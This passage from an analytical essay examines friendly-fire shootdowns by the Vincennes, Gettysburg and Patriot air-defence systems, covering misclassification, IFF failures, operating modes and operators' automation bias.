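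Crowe argued that none of the crew's mistakes had made much difference. Without the F-14 label, the aircraft would still have been "assumed enemy", and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. The absence of a Mode 2 reply would have meant little, because Iranian F-4s that threatened American forces that April had not replied in any mode all day. An aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet was still low enough to attack. Crowe thought that, even without the mistakes, Rogers would have faced an unidentified aircraft from a military airfield that was closing on him during a battle and silent on the radio, with almost no time left.

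But nearly everything this argument relies on was already true at 20 miles, when Rogers refused to fire. Between that refusal and the turn of the key, the aircraft came about eight miles closer, and Rogers heard that it was descending and speeding up. Nobody can separate the effect of the distance from the effect of the false report. But Rogers had shown that he would wait when some of the evidence did not fit an attack, and a correct report of a steady climb would have been more evidence of that kind. Fogarty himself called altitude one of the most useful signs that an aircraft had no hostile intent. I think Crist's "may" is about right.

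If Crowe was right, Rogers would have fired even with accurate information, because the aircraft counted as hostile until someone proved otherwise, and no one could have done so in the time available. That default would have made his veto ineffective even with a clearer screen and a calmer coordinator.

### Track 4474

A different account takes much of the blame off the coordinator. If Rogers asked about the airliner's old track number, as Cox says, and got a correct answer about another aircraft, nobody in that exchange misread anything. The fault would lie in a numbering system that allowed a number to be reassigned within minutes, and in a crew that did not notice the change.

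*Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (Dotterway, 1992) is the most detailed defence of this idea. Dotterway, a US Air Force captain, wrote it as a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School. She plotted the altitudes, ranges and speeds that witnesses remembered, compared them with the Aegis data using correlation and regression, and interviewed Rogers. She concluded that her results supported his argument that there had been a track-number problem and a second aircraft. She therefore thought that stress had mattered less than Fogarty believed, and that the crew's main failure was not telling two aircraft apart when they lacked the kind of feedback that would have corrected them.

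Her method can show that the memories resemble a second aircraft, but not that anyone was looking at one. The memories were already unreliable, and Rogers had an obvious stake in the answer.

Fogarty's finding of no crossover on the data link does not rule out the theory, since it concerned only the number 4131. The stronger evidence against the theory is that the coordinator was already using the new number about three minutes before Rogers fired. At 06:51 he told the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal that track 4131 was an F-14, and he remembered the number changing to 4131 while the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away. It is hard to see how the old number could have misled him in his final reports, although someone else's earlier answer about 4474 might have made those reports easier to believe.

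### What the Navy changed

Fogarty's recommendations for Aegis closely matched the crew's mistakes. He wanted the Navy to reconsider the design of the large screens so that they could show altitude, and to find a way for the IFF range gate to follow a selected track automatically. He also asked for an investigation of the overloaded voice circuit. Crowe supported these recommendations and asked for further work on how the displays could help with rapid decisions. He also wanted the ship's procedures to have the adviser or the air-defence coordinator confirm any important report that changed the picture just as the captain was about to fire.

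Fogarty suggested flying some target drones like airliners during training, with the right IFF codes, close to simulated attackers. Crews would have practiced telling airliners from attackers, which the exercise off the Philippines had left out. He proposed no change to the rules of engagement.

Crist directed that the task force's guidance be corrected so that it no longer labelled every track from Iran "unknown, assumed enemy" by default. The task force had meanwhile reworded its radio warnings. Fogarty wanted the international civil aviation authorities to redraw the Gulf's air routes to keep airliners out of danger. Until they did, he wanted flights to climb to 25,000 feet over land before crossing the water, since a ship was unlikely to take an aircraft that high for a threat.

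Fogarty also recommended studying how stress affects people who operate systems such as Aegis, and Crist suggested measuring how well people performed in battle simulations when they were overloaded. In 1990 the Navy began its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) research programme.

### USS Gettysburg

Thirty-six years later, another Aegis cruiser shot down an aircraft that was no threat to it. On the night of 21 December 2024, USS Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman against Houthi drones and missiles in the Red Sea when it fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. The first missile destroyed one jet moments after its two crew ejected, and the second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. According to the American Homefront Project (2025), the ship had the latest version of Aegis.

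This time the equipment was partly at fault. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes an IFF system that failed intermittently, sometimes displaying out-of-date information. Link 16, which ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had also been dropping out. The people on watch did not know that the IFF was not working, so an aircraft that gave no friendly reply would have looked more suspicious to them than it should have.

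They also believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's 152-page investigation, reports that the crew had tagged the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". The ship then identified at least one of them as an anti-ship cruise missile.

Singer's account of the Vincennes fits the Gettysburg rather better. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology. But this crew also had better evidence available. The Washington Times (2025) quotes the investigators' finding that "multiple data points" should have shown the crew that the aircraft were friendly.

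The human problems resemble those aboard the Vincennes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser", meaning subordinates did not press their doubts or corrections hard enough. The captain had lost track of the situation, and his team could not help him recover. The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with its strike group, so its crew had little practice with the aircraft they were supposed to protect. On the Vincennes in 1988, an officer had warned of a "possible COMAIR", and the captain had only raised his hand in response.

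People outside the ship were slow as well. At 11:25 p.m. GMT the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact labelled as a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a ceasefire, but Air Force Times reports that almost five minutes passed without one. The Gettysburg had launched both missiles by 11:26. A quick order might not have saved the first jet, but the ship had also targeted a third jet, which it did not fire at.

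The Navy found that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet. By December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies, according to The War Zone, and had introduced 15 training initiatives. Some of the faults of 1988 had clearly recurred, particularly an unidentified aircraft being shown as an enemy on the screen and a crew failing to correct its captain. But the Vincennes's sensors had worked well, while the Gettysburg's display could have misled even a crew that followed every lesson from 1988 and checked it more carefully.

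The two investigations also held their captains to different standards. Fogarty judged Rogers by the information "available to and used by" him, and found that he had acted prudently. The Gettysburg's investigators judged the decision to shoot by "the totality of information available", and called it "neither reasonable nor prudent". Rogers would probably have done worse under the later standard, because the read-out that could have shown him the airliner was climbing was on the console of the man next to him.

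## The British Tornado: a classification the crew could not check

Unlike Rogers, the American soldiers who shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado in March 2003 had no neighbouring console that showed the correct information. Nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the computer that had misclassified it as an anti-radiation missile.

The Tornado, serial number ZG710, was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a raid on Baghdad. The first landed safely, according to the Indian think tank CAPSS. At 11:48 p.m. GMT on 22 March, nearly three in the morning in Kuwait, a Patriot missile hit ZG710 at 17,938 feet. The pilot, Flight Lieutenant Kevin Main, and the navigator, Flight Lieutenant David Williams, died instantly.

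The main public source is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the findings of an RAF Board of Inquiry. The Board worked alongside US Army investigators and had the wreckage, the Tornado's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses. It named eight contributory factors, of which five concerned the Patriot battery and one was a fault in the aircraft.

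### How a descending aircraft fitted the criteria

An anti-radiation missile homes in on a radar, so the radar's crew would see it on their screen as an object descending and heading straight toward them. It would not answer an IFF query, because such missiles carry no transponder.

Patriot's computer identified missiles by comparing each track's flight profile with stored criteria, and it treated the lack of an IFF reply as a further sign of a missile. The criteria were very broad because they allowed for the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, a master's thesis at MIT, attributes this breadth to the Army's practice of sending Patriot units all over the world, where they might face missiles that fly in very different ways.

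Main was following the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. McCarthy describes the approach as a combat landing, in which the pilot stays high until close to the base and then dives towards the runway. As the Tornado began to descend, its flight profile met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. It was also not answering IFF queries, so the crew's display showed it as a missile coming directly towards them.

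The computer misclassified the Tornado because it compared the plane's path with criteria wide enough to include an aircraft coming in to land. Nothing in the Board's findings suggests that the radar had measured that path wrongly. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

Tighter criteria may cause the computer to miss a missile that nobody expected the enemy to have. In this war that risk would have been small. The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) reports that Iraq never fired anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems. A crew that dismissed every warning of an anti-radiation missile would therefore have missed no real attack, though no crew could have known this in the first days of the invasion.

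### No answer to the IFF query

The battery queried the Tornado in the encrypted Mode 4 and got no reply. A reply would have prevented the classification and the shot. The Board concluded that the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply.

Main and Williams did not know about the IFF failure. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started, and there is evidence that Williams checked the IFF switches at the right times during the flight. But some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. The RAF had a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew could follow it only if they knew of the failure. The Board also found the written instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

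Other people had chances to notice a problem with the Tornado's IFF. An RAF unit with Rapier air defence missiles regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft and logged no fault with ZG710. But the Board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF query during the mission. McCarthy points out that air traffic controllers commonly query aircraft as they enter controlled airspace, and that the official reports do not mention anyone doing so for this flight.

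The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft in Iraq carried, because nobody had loaded the codes. The Board counted this as a contributory factor, and McCarthy calls Mode 1 a double-check that the crew lacked. This may overstate its value, because the Tornado would not have replied in Mode 1 either if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder. Loading the codes could have prevented the shootdown only if the fault was limited to Mode 4, which is less likely because there was no confirmed reply at any point in the mission.

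According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command, which ran the American side of the war, found that the failed IFF transponder had caused Patriot to misidentify the aircraft. A working transponder would have prevented the shootdown, but a silent one only leaves an aircraft unidentified. The computer labelled the Tornado a missile because its classification criteria were so broad. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and named the criteria and the rules of engagement as well as the IFF failure.

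### Permission to fire in self-defence

The battery was in Kuwait to protect troops from ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reported that Patriot units had no assigned role against aircraft in this war but were allowed to defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles.

The label therefore determined who could decide to shoot, as well as what the crew thought they were shooting at. The crew could fire on their own authority because the computer displayed an anti-radiation missile. Attacking an unidentified aircraft would have been outside the battery's assigned role.

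Such a rule makes sense because an anti-radiation missile can destroy the radar within about a minute, and a crew that had to ask a distant headquarters for permission might lose the radar before the answer came. The troops behind it would then have no defence against ballistic missiles. Central Command found that the crew had followed the rules and not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline.

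The Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but thought the rules were not robust enough to stop a battery from classifying a friendly aircraft as a missile and then firing at it. Permission to fire depended on the classification, so when the computer misclassified the aircraft, the crew were also authorized to fire at it.

### Who authorised the shot, and in which mode

The public record does not show which mode the battery was using. The Ministry of Defence writes that "the Patriot crew launched the missile" but does not specify the mode or who gave the order. It adds that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and that the Tornado would probably have survived if they had delayed firing. This account fits semi-automatic mode, as does Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, which describes the soldiers acting on the computer's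 recommendation.

Hawley's account suggests instead that the battery was in automatic mode. He blames the Army's reliance on that mode for both 2003 shootdowns. He also describes how, after the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system "could remain in automatic engagement mode" without firing. The word "remain" implies that batteries had been using automatic mode, but he does not say which mode this battery was in. The Defense Science Board calls Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic", which could refer to the classification and the recommendation as easily as to the launch.

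The word "autonomous" causes some of the confusion. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which sounds as though the computer fired by itself. The Board used the word to mean that the battery was working without its normal links to battalion headquarters.

Semi-automatic mode is somewhat more likely, because the investigation that examined this shot most closely describes people deciding to fire and then firing. The authority to fire came from within the battery, under the self-defence rules. Neither the Board's summary nor Central Command's announcement names the person who used that authority.

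The Patriot's operating mode would have mattered most if the crew had been undecided. They believed the system's classification, so the Tornado was in much the same danger in either mode.

### One minute in the control station

The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had its own voice and data links. McCarthy thinks this relay was too slow to be useful against an apparent missile attack.

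| What the crew might have consulted | What they got | Could it have exposed the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol on the display | Anti-radiation missile, coming straight at them | No, the symbol was the error |
| Mode 4 query | No reply | No, the computer had already counted the silence |
| Mode 1 query | Nothing, for lack of codes | Only if the fault had spared Mode 1 |
| Battalion headquarters, by radio relay | Nothing in time | Yes, with a faster connection |
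| Battalion headquarters, by data link | Nothing, for lack of equipment | Probably |
| The same track a little later | Nothing, because they fired | Probably |

The Times equates the minute with the Tornado's distance from the battery, about 16 miles. An aircraft would have to fly at 960 miles an hour to cover that in a minute, far too fast for one coming in to land. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) gives 16 miles as the distance to the air base, which is more plausible. The minute is more likely the Board's estimate of how long the crew had to decide whether to fire at what they took for a missile.

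### Why a second look was not independent evidence

If one of the soldiers had doubted the label and looked at the screen again, the symbol would still have been there, because the computer was applying the same criteria to much the same flight path. Asking a colleague to look would not have provided an independent check, because both would have been reading the same classification.

The computer had already used the missing IFF reply when it classified the object as a missile, so anyone who then took the missing reply as separate confirmation was counting the same fact twice.

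The track's height, speed and course could have served as partly independent evidence, because the classification criteria were wrong but the measurements were not. Someone who knew how Iraqi anti-radiation missiles flew might have noticed that this object was flying differently. McCarthy recommends training crews to notice such differences so that they can override the computer.

In March 2003 the crew were poorly placed to try it. The Board called them fully trained, but their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on false alarms. The computer's criteria were also generic, so a soldier who compared the track with what he had learned would have applied much the same broad description of a missile. It is hard to judge how well he could have checked the classification, because the Ministry of Defence's summary gives neither the criteria nor the Tornado's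 speed.

Checking the track again some seconds later would have been more useful than rechecking it immediately, because the computer would have had new data, even with the same radar and criteria. A missile homing in on the battery would have kept coming, while an aircraft heading for a runway would eventually turn or level off. The Board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado once its path changed.

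Waiting was thus the most promising way for the crew to use their veto, but if the missile had been real, they would have lost time they needed. The crew had learned to react quickly and engage early, for reasons that were not specific to this case.

### Who could have told them

Battalion headquarters was the crew's best source of outside information. With a working data link, it could have passed on identifications from elsewhere, including those from AWACS, the American radar aircraft that follow air traffic across a region. An AWACS crew that had tracked ZG710 out of Iraq would have known it had been in the air far longer than any missile of this kind. The Board thought a wider picture would probably have helped the Patriot crew recognise a friendly aircraft without a working IFF.

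Even so, outside information can also depend on IFF. AWACS crews use it too, so a Tornado whose IFF had been silent for the whole mission might have been unidentified to them as well. The raid's planners had better evidence, because they knew that two Tornados were due back at Ali Al Salem that night, and a power failure aboard one of them could not change the schedule. If the battery had had a direct line to someone with that schedule, a single question about friendly aircraft near the base might have been enough to make the crew wait.

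A connection alone would not have guaranteed this. Eleven days later, another Patriot unit shot down the Navy F/A-18 although an E-3 AWACS aircraft had been reporting it as friendly, according to the research organisation CNA (2018).

The relay was too slow to help in the final minute, but McCarthy notes that headquarters could have used it earlier to tell the crew to enter narrower criteria by hand. The crew could also have entered the Mode 1 codes by hand, though the Board thought the missing links might have made those codes harder to obtain. McCarthy also criticises headquarters for letting the battery work with only one means of identifying aircraft. But headquarters had to protect the troops from Iraqi missiles straight away, and taking the battery out of action until its equipment arrived would have left a gap in that protection.

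The Board also found that the planners of the air routes might have sent ZG710 home by a different route if they had considered where the Patriot batteries were and where their missiles were likely to fly. A better route would have protected the Tornado even with the same transponder, criteria and crew. At the inquest in 2006, the coroner, Andrew Walker, called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and criticised the decision to place the battery so close to a busy flightpath.

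### The Defense Science Board's three shortfalls

Between August 2003 and June 2004, a Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The task force counted eight of the engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. It attributed the attacks on friendly forces to shortfalls in IFF, in shared awareness and in Patriot's operating philosophy.

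Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly". It had also done badly in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the campaign, above some 60 Patriot units. Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare failure was likely to matter eventually, and a fault like the one aboard ZG710 was to be expected somewhere in the force. The task force wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft as well as better IFF.

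Shared awareness was poor because Patriot, AWACS and the Navy's Aegis ships did not exchange and match their tracks in the way many people assumed. The task force wrote that a Patriot battery on the battlefield "can be very much alone", with its battalion headquarters as its closest connection. In a third incident, the error was reversed when an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was an enemy missile site.

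The task force used "operating philosophy" to mean a largely automatic system whose operators had learned to trust the software. That design suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were 41,000 friendly sorties and only nine missile engagements, a ratio that the task force rounded to 4,000 to one. The design was clearly a poor fit for those conditions, though working out how far a crew should believe a warning requires a separate calculation.

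The task force recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training. For the battery that shot down ZG710, this would have helped only with better links to the rest of the force. Its crew could already refuse to fire and had about a minute to decide. Without outside information, more control would not have helped them find out that the classification was wrong.

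## The Navy F/A-18: an order whose effect was not understood

On 24 March 2003, the day after a Patriot missile destroyed the Tornado, an American F-16 pilot attacked a Patriot battery. Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery* reports that the battery's radar had locked on to the jet about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. CNN's *F-16 Hits Patriot Missile Site in Southern Iraq* (2003) gives the time as 7:40 a.m. Eastern, mid-afternoon in Iraq. Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems, so the American missile is the only one known to have hit a Patriot radar in this war.

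The Air Force insisted that the pilot had not known whose radar it was. An article about the clash in Trench Art, a military website, quotes another airman, an F-16 pilot, who was glad the Army had one fewer radar to aim at pilots. Patriot radars had regularly locked on to friendly aircraft, and pilots had responded with evasive manoeuvres and frantic calls asking AWACS to make the battery break the lock.

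### Launchers on standby

Commanders reacted by adding a step before a battery could fire. Patriot crews could choose the mode separately for each kind of threat, as Paul Scharre explains in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons. Batteries now had to use semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, which is what the computer had classified the Tornado as, but could stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which can leave a crew very little time. They also had to keep their launchers on standby, so the radar and computer went on tracking targets but no missile could launch until somebody made the launchers ready. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired.

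The table gives what happened next if nobody did anything more.

| Label on the track | Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until a person authorises it |
| Ballistic missile | Automatic | No launch | Launch, unless a person stops it |

To fire at an anti-radiation missile, a person had to make the launchers ready and then authorise the shot. But for ballistic missiles, the computer was already set to fire at anything that met its criteria, and it needed only a ready launcher. An order to make the launchers ready was therefore an order to fire, so any second check had to be finished before the order was given.

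### The night of 2 April

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White, a 30-year-old Navy pilot, was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk from a bombing raid. His F/A-18 and another were near Karbala, where the US 3rd Infantry Division was advancing on Baghdad. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) identifies the Patriot unit that shot him down as Echo Battery. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had been embedded with the battery earlier in the war but left before the shootdown, and his account of it relies on unnamed Army sources. Intelligence officers had warned the battery's battalion to expect missiles with chemical warheads around Karbala.

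US Central Command published a summary of its investigation in December 2004. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile to battalion headquarters, which accepted the report. Seconds later, another battery, closer to the front, detected what it took for the same missile and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The operators became more confident with each report. Riggs's sources said that Echo's display showed the missile launching from Iraq and predicted that it would hit the battery, and that the track did not look like any false track the crew had seen.

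The tactical director, the officer in charge of engagements at battalion headquarters, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to be prepared to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. Two missiles were launched. Riggs writes that the crew could have called up the target's speed by pressing a tab on the display, but the missiles were gone before anyone could check it.

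There was no ballistic missile. The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by colliding with it and switches on its own seeker as it gets close. The ground radar sent them to where the missile was supposed to be, and their seekers found White's F/A-18 there. White saw two white flashes through his night-vision equipment, reported them by radio and tried to evade. The interceptors hit his aircraft less than ten seconds later and killed him, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

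### How two radars can create a missile

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Patriot batteries normally spread out to cover an area, but during the advance they lined the main highway to Baghdad, where their radars may have overlapped. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how overlapping radars could have produced false missile tracks.

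A radar works out distance from how long an echo takes to return. If a second radar of the same type is tracking the same aircraft, the first may pick up an echo of the second one's pulse and treat it as its own. The calculated distance is then wrong by

(c·Δt + ΔR) / 2

where c is the speed of light, Δt is how much later the second radar sent its pulse, and ΔR is how much farther that radar is from the aircraft. Suppose it is 10 kilometres farther away and transmits 100 microseconds later. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the first radar registers an object 20 kilometres beyond the aircraft. If the delay then grows by seven microseconds every second, the object appears to move away from the aircraft at about a kilometre a second. That is roughly three times the speed of sound, as fast as an Iraqi missile, although the aircraft is flying quite normally.

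Hawley writes that White was simply in the wrong place at the wrong time. If Postol's guess is right, White's position was less of a coincidence. The false object would have appeared in the same direction as the aircraft whose echoes produced it, so an interceptor flying toward the false object could easily have come across that aircraft.

The guess may also explain why the sources disagree about what the crews saw. Central Command and the Defense Science Board wrote that Patriot operators or their system mistook the jet itself for a ballistic missile. Hawley and Scharre describe a track that matched no real object, and Scharre adds that White's jet appeared separately on the radar as an aircraft, with its IFF working. MIT Technology Review, summarising Postol, suggests that Patriot may have matched false targets to real aircraft nearby, which could have led to either description.

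The agreement between the two batteries was much weaker evidence than the operators thought. Interference between radars can mislead both batteries, so the second report was not independent of the first. The AWACS report that White's jet was friendly was independent, but a crew that knew a friendly jet was there could still have believed that a missile was in the same part of the sky.

Scharre calls the interference novel and unexpected, and Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), thinks it would have been hard to discover while Patriot was in development. But this battalion had seen it before the invasion, when Riggs watched false missiles appear repeatedly on its screens in Kuwait. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre yelling "Don't shoot!", and soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's training equipment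 could not reproduce the false tracks for practice. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

### Central Command's account of the order

The Washington Post reported that headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News quotes the same summary as saying that headquarters "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", after which two missiles launched. This is closer to Hawley's version because headquarters only changed the state of the launchers. The summary does not specify whether a person or the computer fired.

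The two accounts differ more over what the director intended. Central Command wrote that headquarters had to launch an interceptor quickly, which suggests that the staff had decided to shoot. If so, the order had the effect they wanted, and their mistake was believing the track. If Hawley is right, nobody at headquarters had decided to shoot yet.

Hawley is probably more reliable on the order and the mode, because he led the Army's study of how its crews had worked with Patriot in this war. But he doesn't explain how he knows what the director had in mind. Recordings might have helped, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. Central Command also found that soldiers had violated the procedures for reaching launch status. It gave no details, so the violation could have been a skipped check or something much more minor.

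### Less than ten seconds to abort

The missiles could still be aborted after launch. An Army board of inquiry concluded that there had been enough evidence at the time to do so, and recommended reprimanding the tactical director. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency, once one knows an outcome, to think it was easier to foresee than it was.

The timing supports Hawley. White saw the launch less than ten seconds before impact, and the director had no more time than that. In that time the director would have had to realise that missiles had been launched, reject a track that two batteries and headquarters had accepted, and get the missiles destroyed.

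The board was probably right that the evidence existed. White's IFF was replying, AWACS had identified him as friendly, and the operator could check the track's speed by pressing a button. But Hawley does not specify which evidence the board meant, and an operator with ten seconds could not have used evidence that would take a minute to gather and compare.

The director had one reason to abort even without new information about the target. If Hawley is right about the order, the launch surprised the director, and a weapon that fires unexpectedly may be making other errors too. That would have been reason enough to abort on a test range. But near Karbala, the director believed that a missile, perhaps with a chemical warhead, was about to hit American soldiers and that an abort would leave them undefended, so the unintended launch may even have come as a relief.

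A battery about 100 miles to the south had more time that night. Its display had shown the other F/A-18 as an unknown target, then suddenly as a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources said that the officers had orders to launch but waited, examined the flight data more closely and held fire. They could do this only because their missiles had not already launched. Presumably the launchers were still on standby or the battery was in semi-automatic mode. Echo's crew had the same data but no time to examine it once the launchers were ready.

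### Knowing what the system will do next

A person with a veto needs to know what state the system is in and what it will do if nobody intervenes. The tactical director apparently expected to have another chance to decide after the launchers were ready. In semi-automatic mode that would have been correct, and the order would have sensibly saved time without committing anyone to fire. In automatic mode, the order left no further chance to refuse before launch. An officer who knew everything about the target but not the mode could have made the same mistake.

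Hawley allows that the director either did not know that ready launchers would fire automatically or forgot it under pressure. Better training would help with a lack of knowledge, but a director who forgot would have needed a reminder when giving the order, such as a battery officer replying that the system was in automatic mode and would fire at once. The battery's crew may have known this and assumed that headquarters did too. The Army researchers who studied Patriot after the war concluded that its main human problem was "loss of effective control", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*.

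Aegis crews use a similar arrangement without the same confusion. Their ships have a key that cuts power to the weapons when turned to red. Scharre watched a crew in a simulator set Aegis to fully automatic with the key at red. When an officer turned the key to green, the missiles launched within seconds, much as they had at Echo Battery. But everyone in the room knew that turning the key to green meant firing, and after an earlier shot the officer had turned it straight back to red. In a last demonstration, the crew aborted a missile in flight.

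Those sailors were rehearsing a planned shot and were not under attack, so their job was much easier than the tactical director's. Even so, the demonstration suggests that keeping launchers on standby was a workable safeguard, as long as everyone treated the order to make them ready as the decision to fire.

### Permission from the Air Force

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that a battery could then shoot only when the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved it. A battery that heard nothing could not fire, so a missing message no longer put friendly aircraft at risk. The rule also gave the decision to people who could see far more of the air traffic than a battery could.

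In return, the rule removed much of the missile defence that Patriot was in Iraq to provide, because a ballistic missile can often arrive before a battery can request and get permission to fire. Hawley thinks the rule effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot fired no more missiles during the campaign. Luckily, there were no more ballistic missiles for it to shoot at, so the added risk to troops on the ground led to no casualties.

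The new rule's benefit is also hard to measure, because some crews had already stopped trusting their screens. Riggs's sources said that on the day after the shootdown, Echo Battery's display showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the battery was out of contact with headquarters. They were probably friendly aircraft. Echo still had authority to fire when out of contact, so the new rule had evidently not reached it, but its officers held fire because they did not trust the system.

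Trench Art describes a milder change, in which commanders barred crews from using fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF. Both accounts may be true, since a battery that needs permission for every shot cannot fire automatically. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons inspector at the Pentagon, told SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot operators which aircraft were likely to fly over them, and that operators could have more say in firing without adding too much time. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot.

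## Why crews accept the machine's answer

In 2004 the Army Research Laboratory received an emailed question from Major General Michael Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, Texas, home of the Army's air defence school. He wanted to know how to make Patriot operators vigilant at the right moment, and described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Two of the eleven targets that American Patriot units had engaged in the 2003 war were the Tornado and the F/A-18.

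*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the people who use it. According to Hawley, Vane thought the operators showed a "lack of vigilance", a "lack of cognizance" of what their displays showed, and an "absolute trust in automation". Correcting one of these failings may not help with the others.

### Vigilance, awareness and automation bias

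Loss of vigilance is the decline in a person's attention during a long watch in which nothing happens. It leads people to notice problems late or miss them. Sustained watching is hard and stressful mental work, and Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect operators to keep it up.

An operator can be wide awake and still lose situation awareness, which is usually defined as perceiving the things around you, understanding what they mean and anticipating what they will do next. Automation tends to erode it because the computer now does the work that used to give operators their own picture of events. When something abnormal happens, they need time to rebuild that picture before they can sensibly intervene. Hawley thinks this rush to rebuild it is what Vane meant by the minute of panic.

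Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without adequate checking, even when contrary evidence is available. Some people never look at that evidence, some look at it without taking it in, and others give it less weight than the machine's answer.

Suppose Dora, the officer who telephones the coastguard before her battery fires, lets a helicopter be shot down one night. If she was half asleep and never noticed the recommendation, she had lost vigilance. This could have harmed the helicopter only if the battery was in automatic mode. If she noticed the recommendation but didn't know a rescue was under way, she lacked situation awareness. If she had the time and a working telephone but didn't call because the radar is nearly always right, she showed automation bias.

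Researchers do not always distinguish the three. Hawley, for example, counts poor monitoring among the effects of automation bias. But the distinction matters for the Patriot shootdowns, because lost vigilance explains them least well. Both crews noticed the threat their display showed and took it seriously.

Poor situation awareness clearly contributed to both shootdowns. The crew that shot down the Tornado had no data link to headquarters, so they knew little about the aircraft around them. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown apparently failed to anticipate what Patriot would do once its launchers were ready.

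Automation bias is harder to establish for the Tornado shootdown, because the Patriot crew had so little information to check the label against. It fits the F/A-18 shootdown better. According to a 2019 CNA report quoted by Brookings, the operator in that case approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". But if Hawley's account of the order is correct, nobody approved a recommendation to fire, and the lack of scrutiny came earlier, when two batteries and their headquarters accepted the track.

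### How the Army came to trust Patriot

Several boards of inquiry had already reconstructed the two nights, so Vane asked how the air defence branch had got into a position where such accidents were almost inevitable. Hawley and his colleagues spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They named the work the Patriot Vigilance project, after Vane's complaint, although most of their findings concerned decisions that other people had made years before the war.

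In their account, Patriot's designers automated what they could and left operators to "take care of" the rest. Nobody worked out exactly what the remaining tasks were, whether people could do them, or how to train people for them. Over some 20 years, each upgrade gave the computer more to do, and the crew's job gradually changed from operating the system to supervising it. But the Army went on selecting, training and assessing soldiers much as before.

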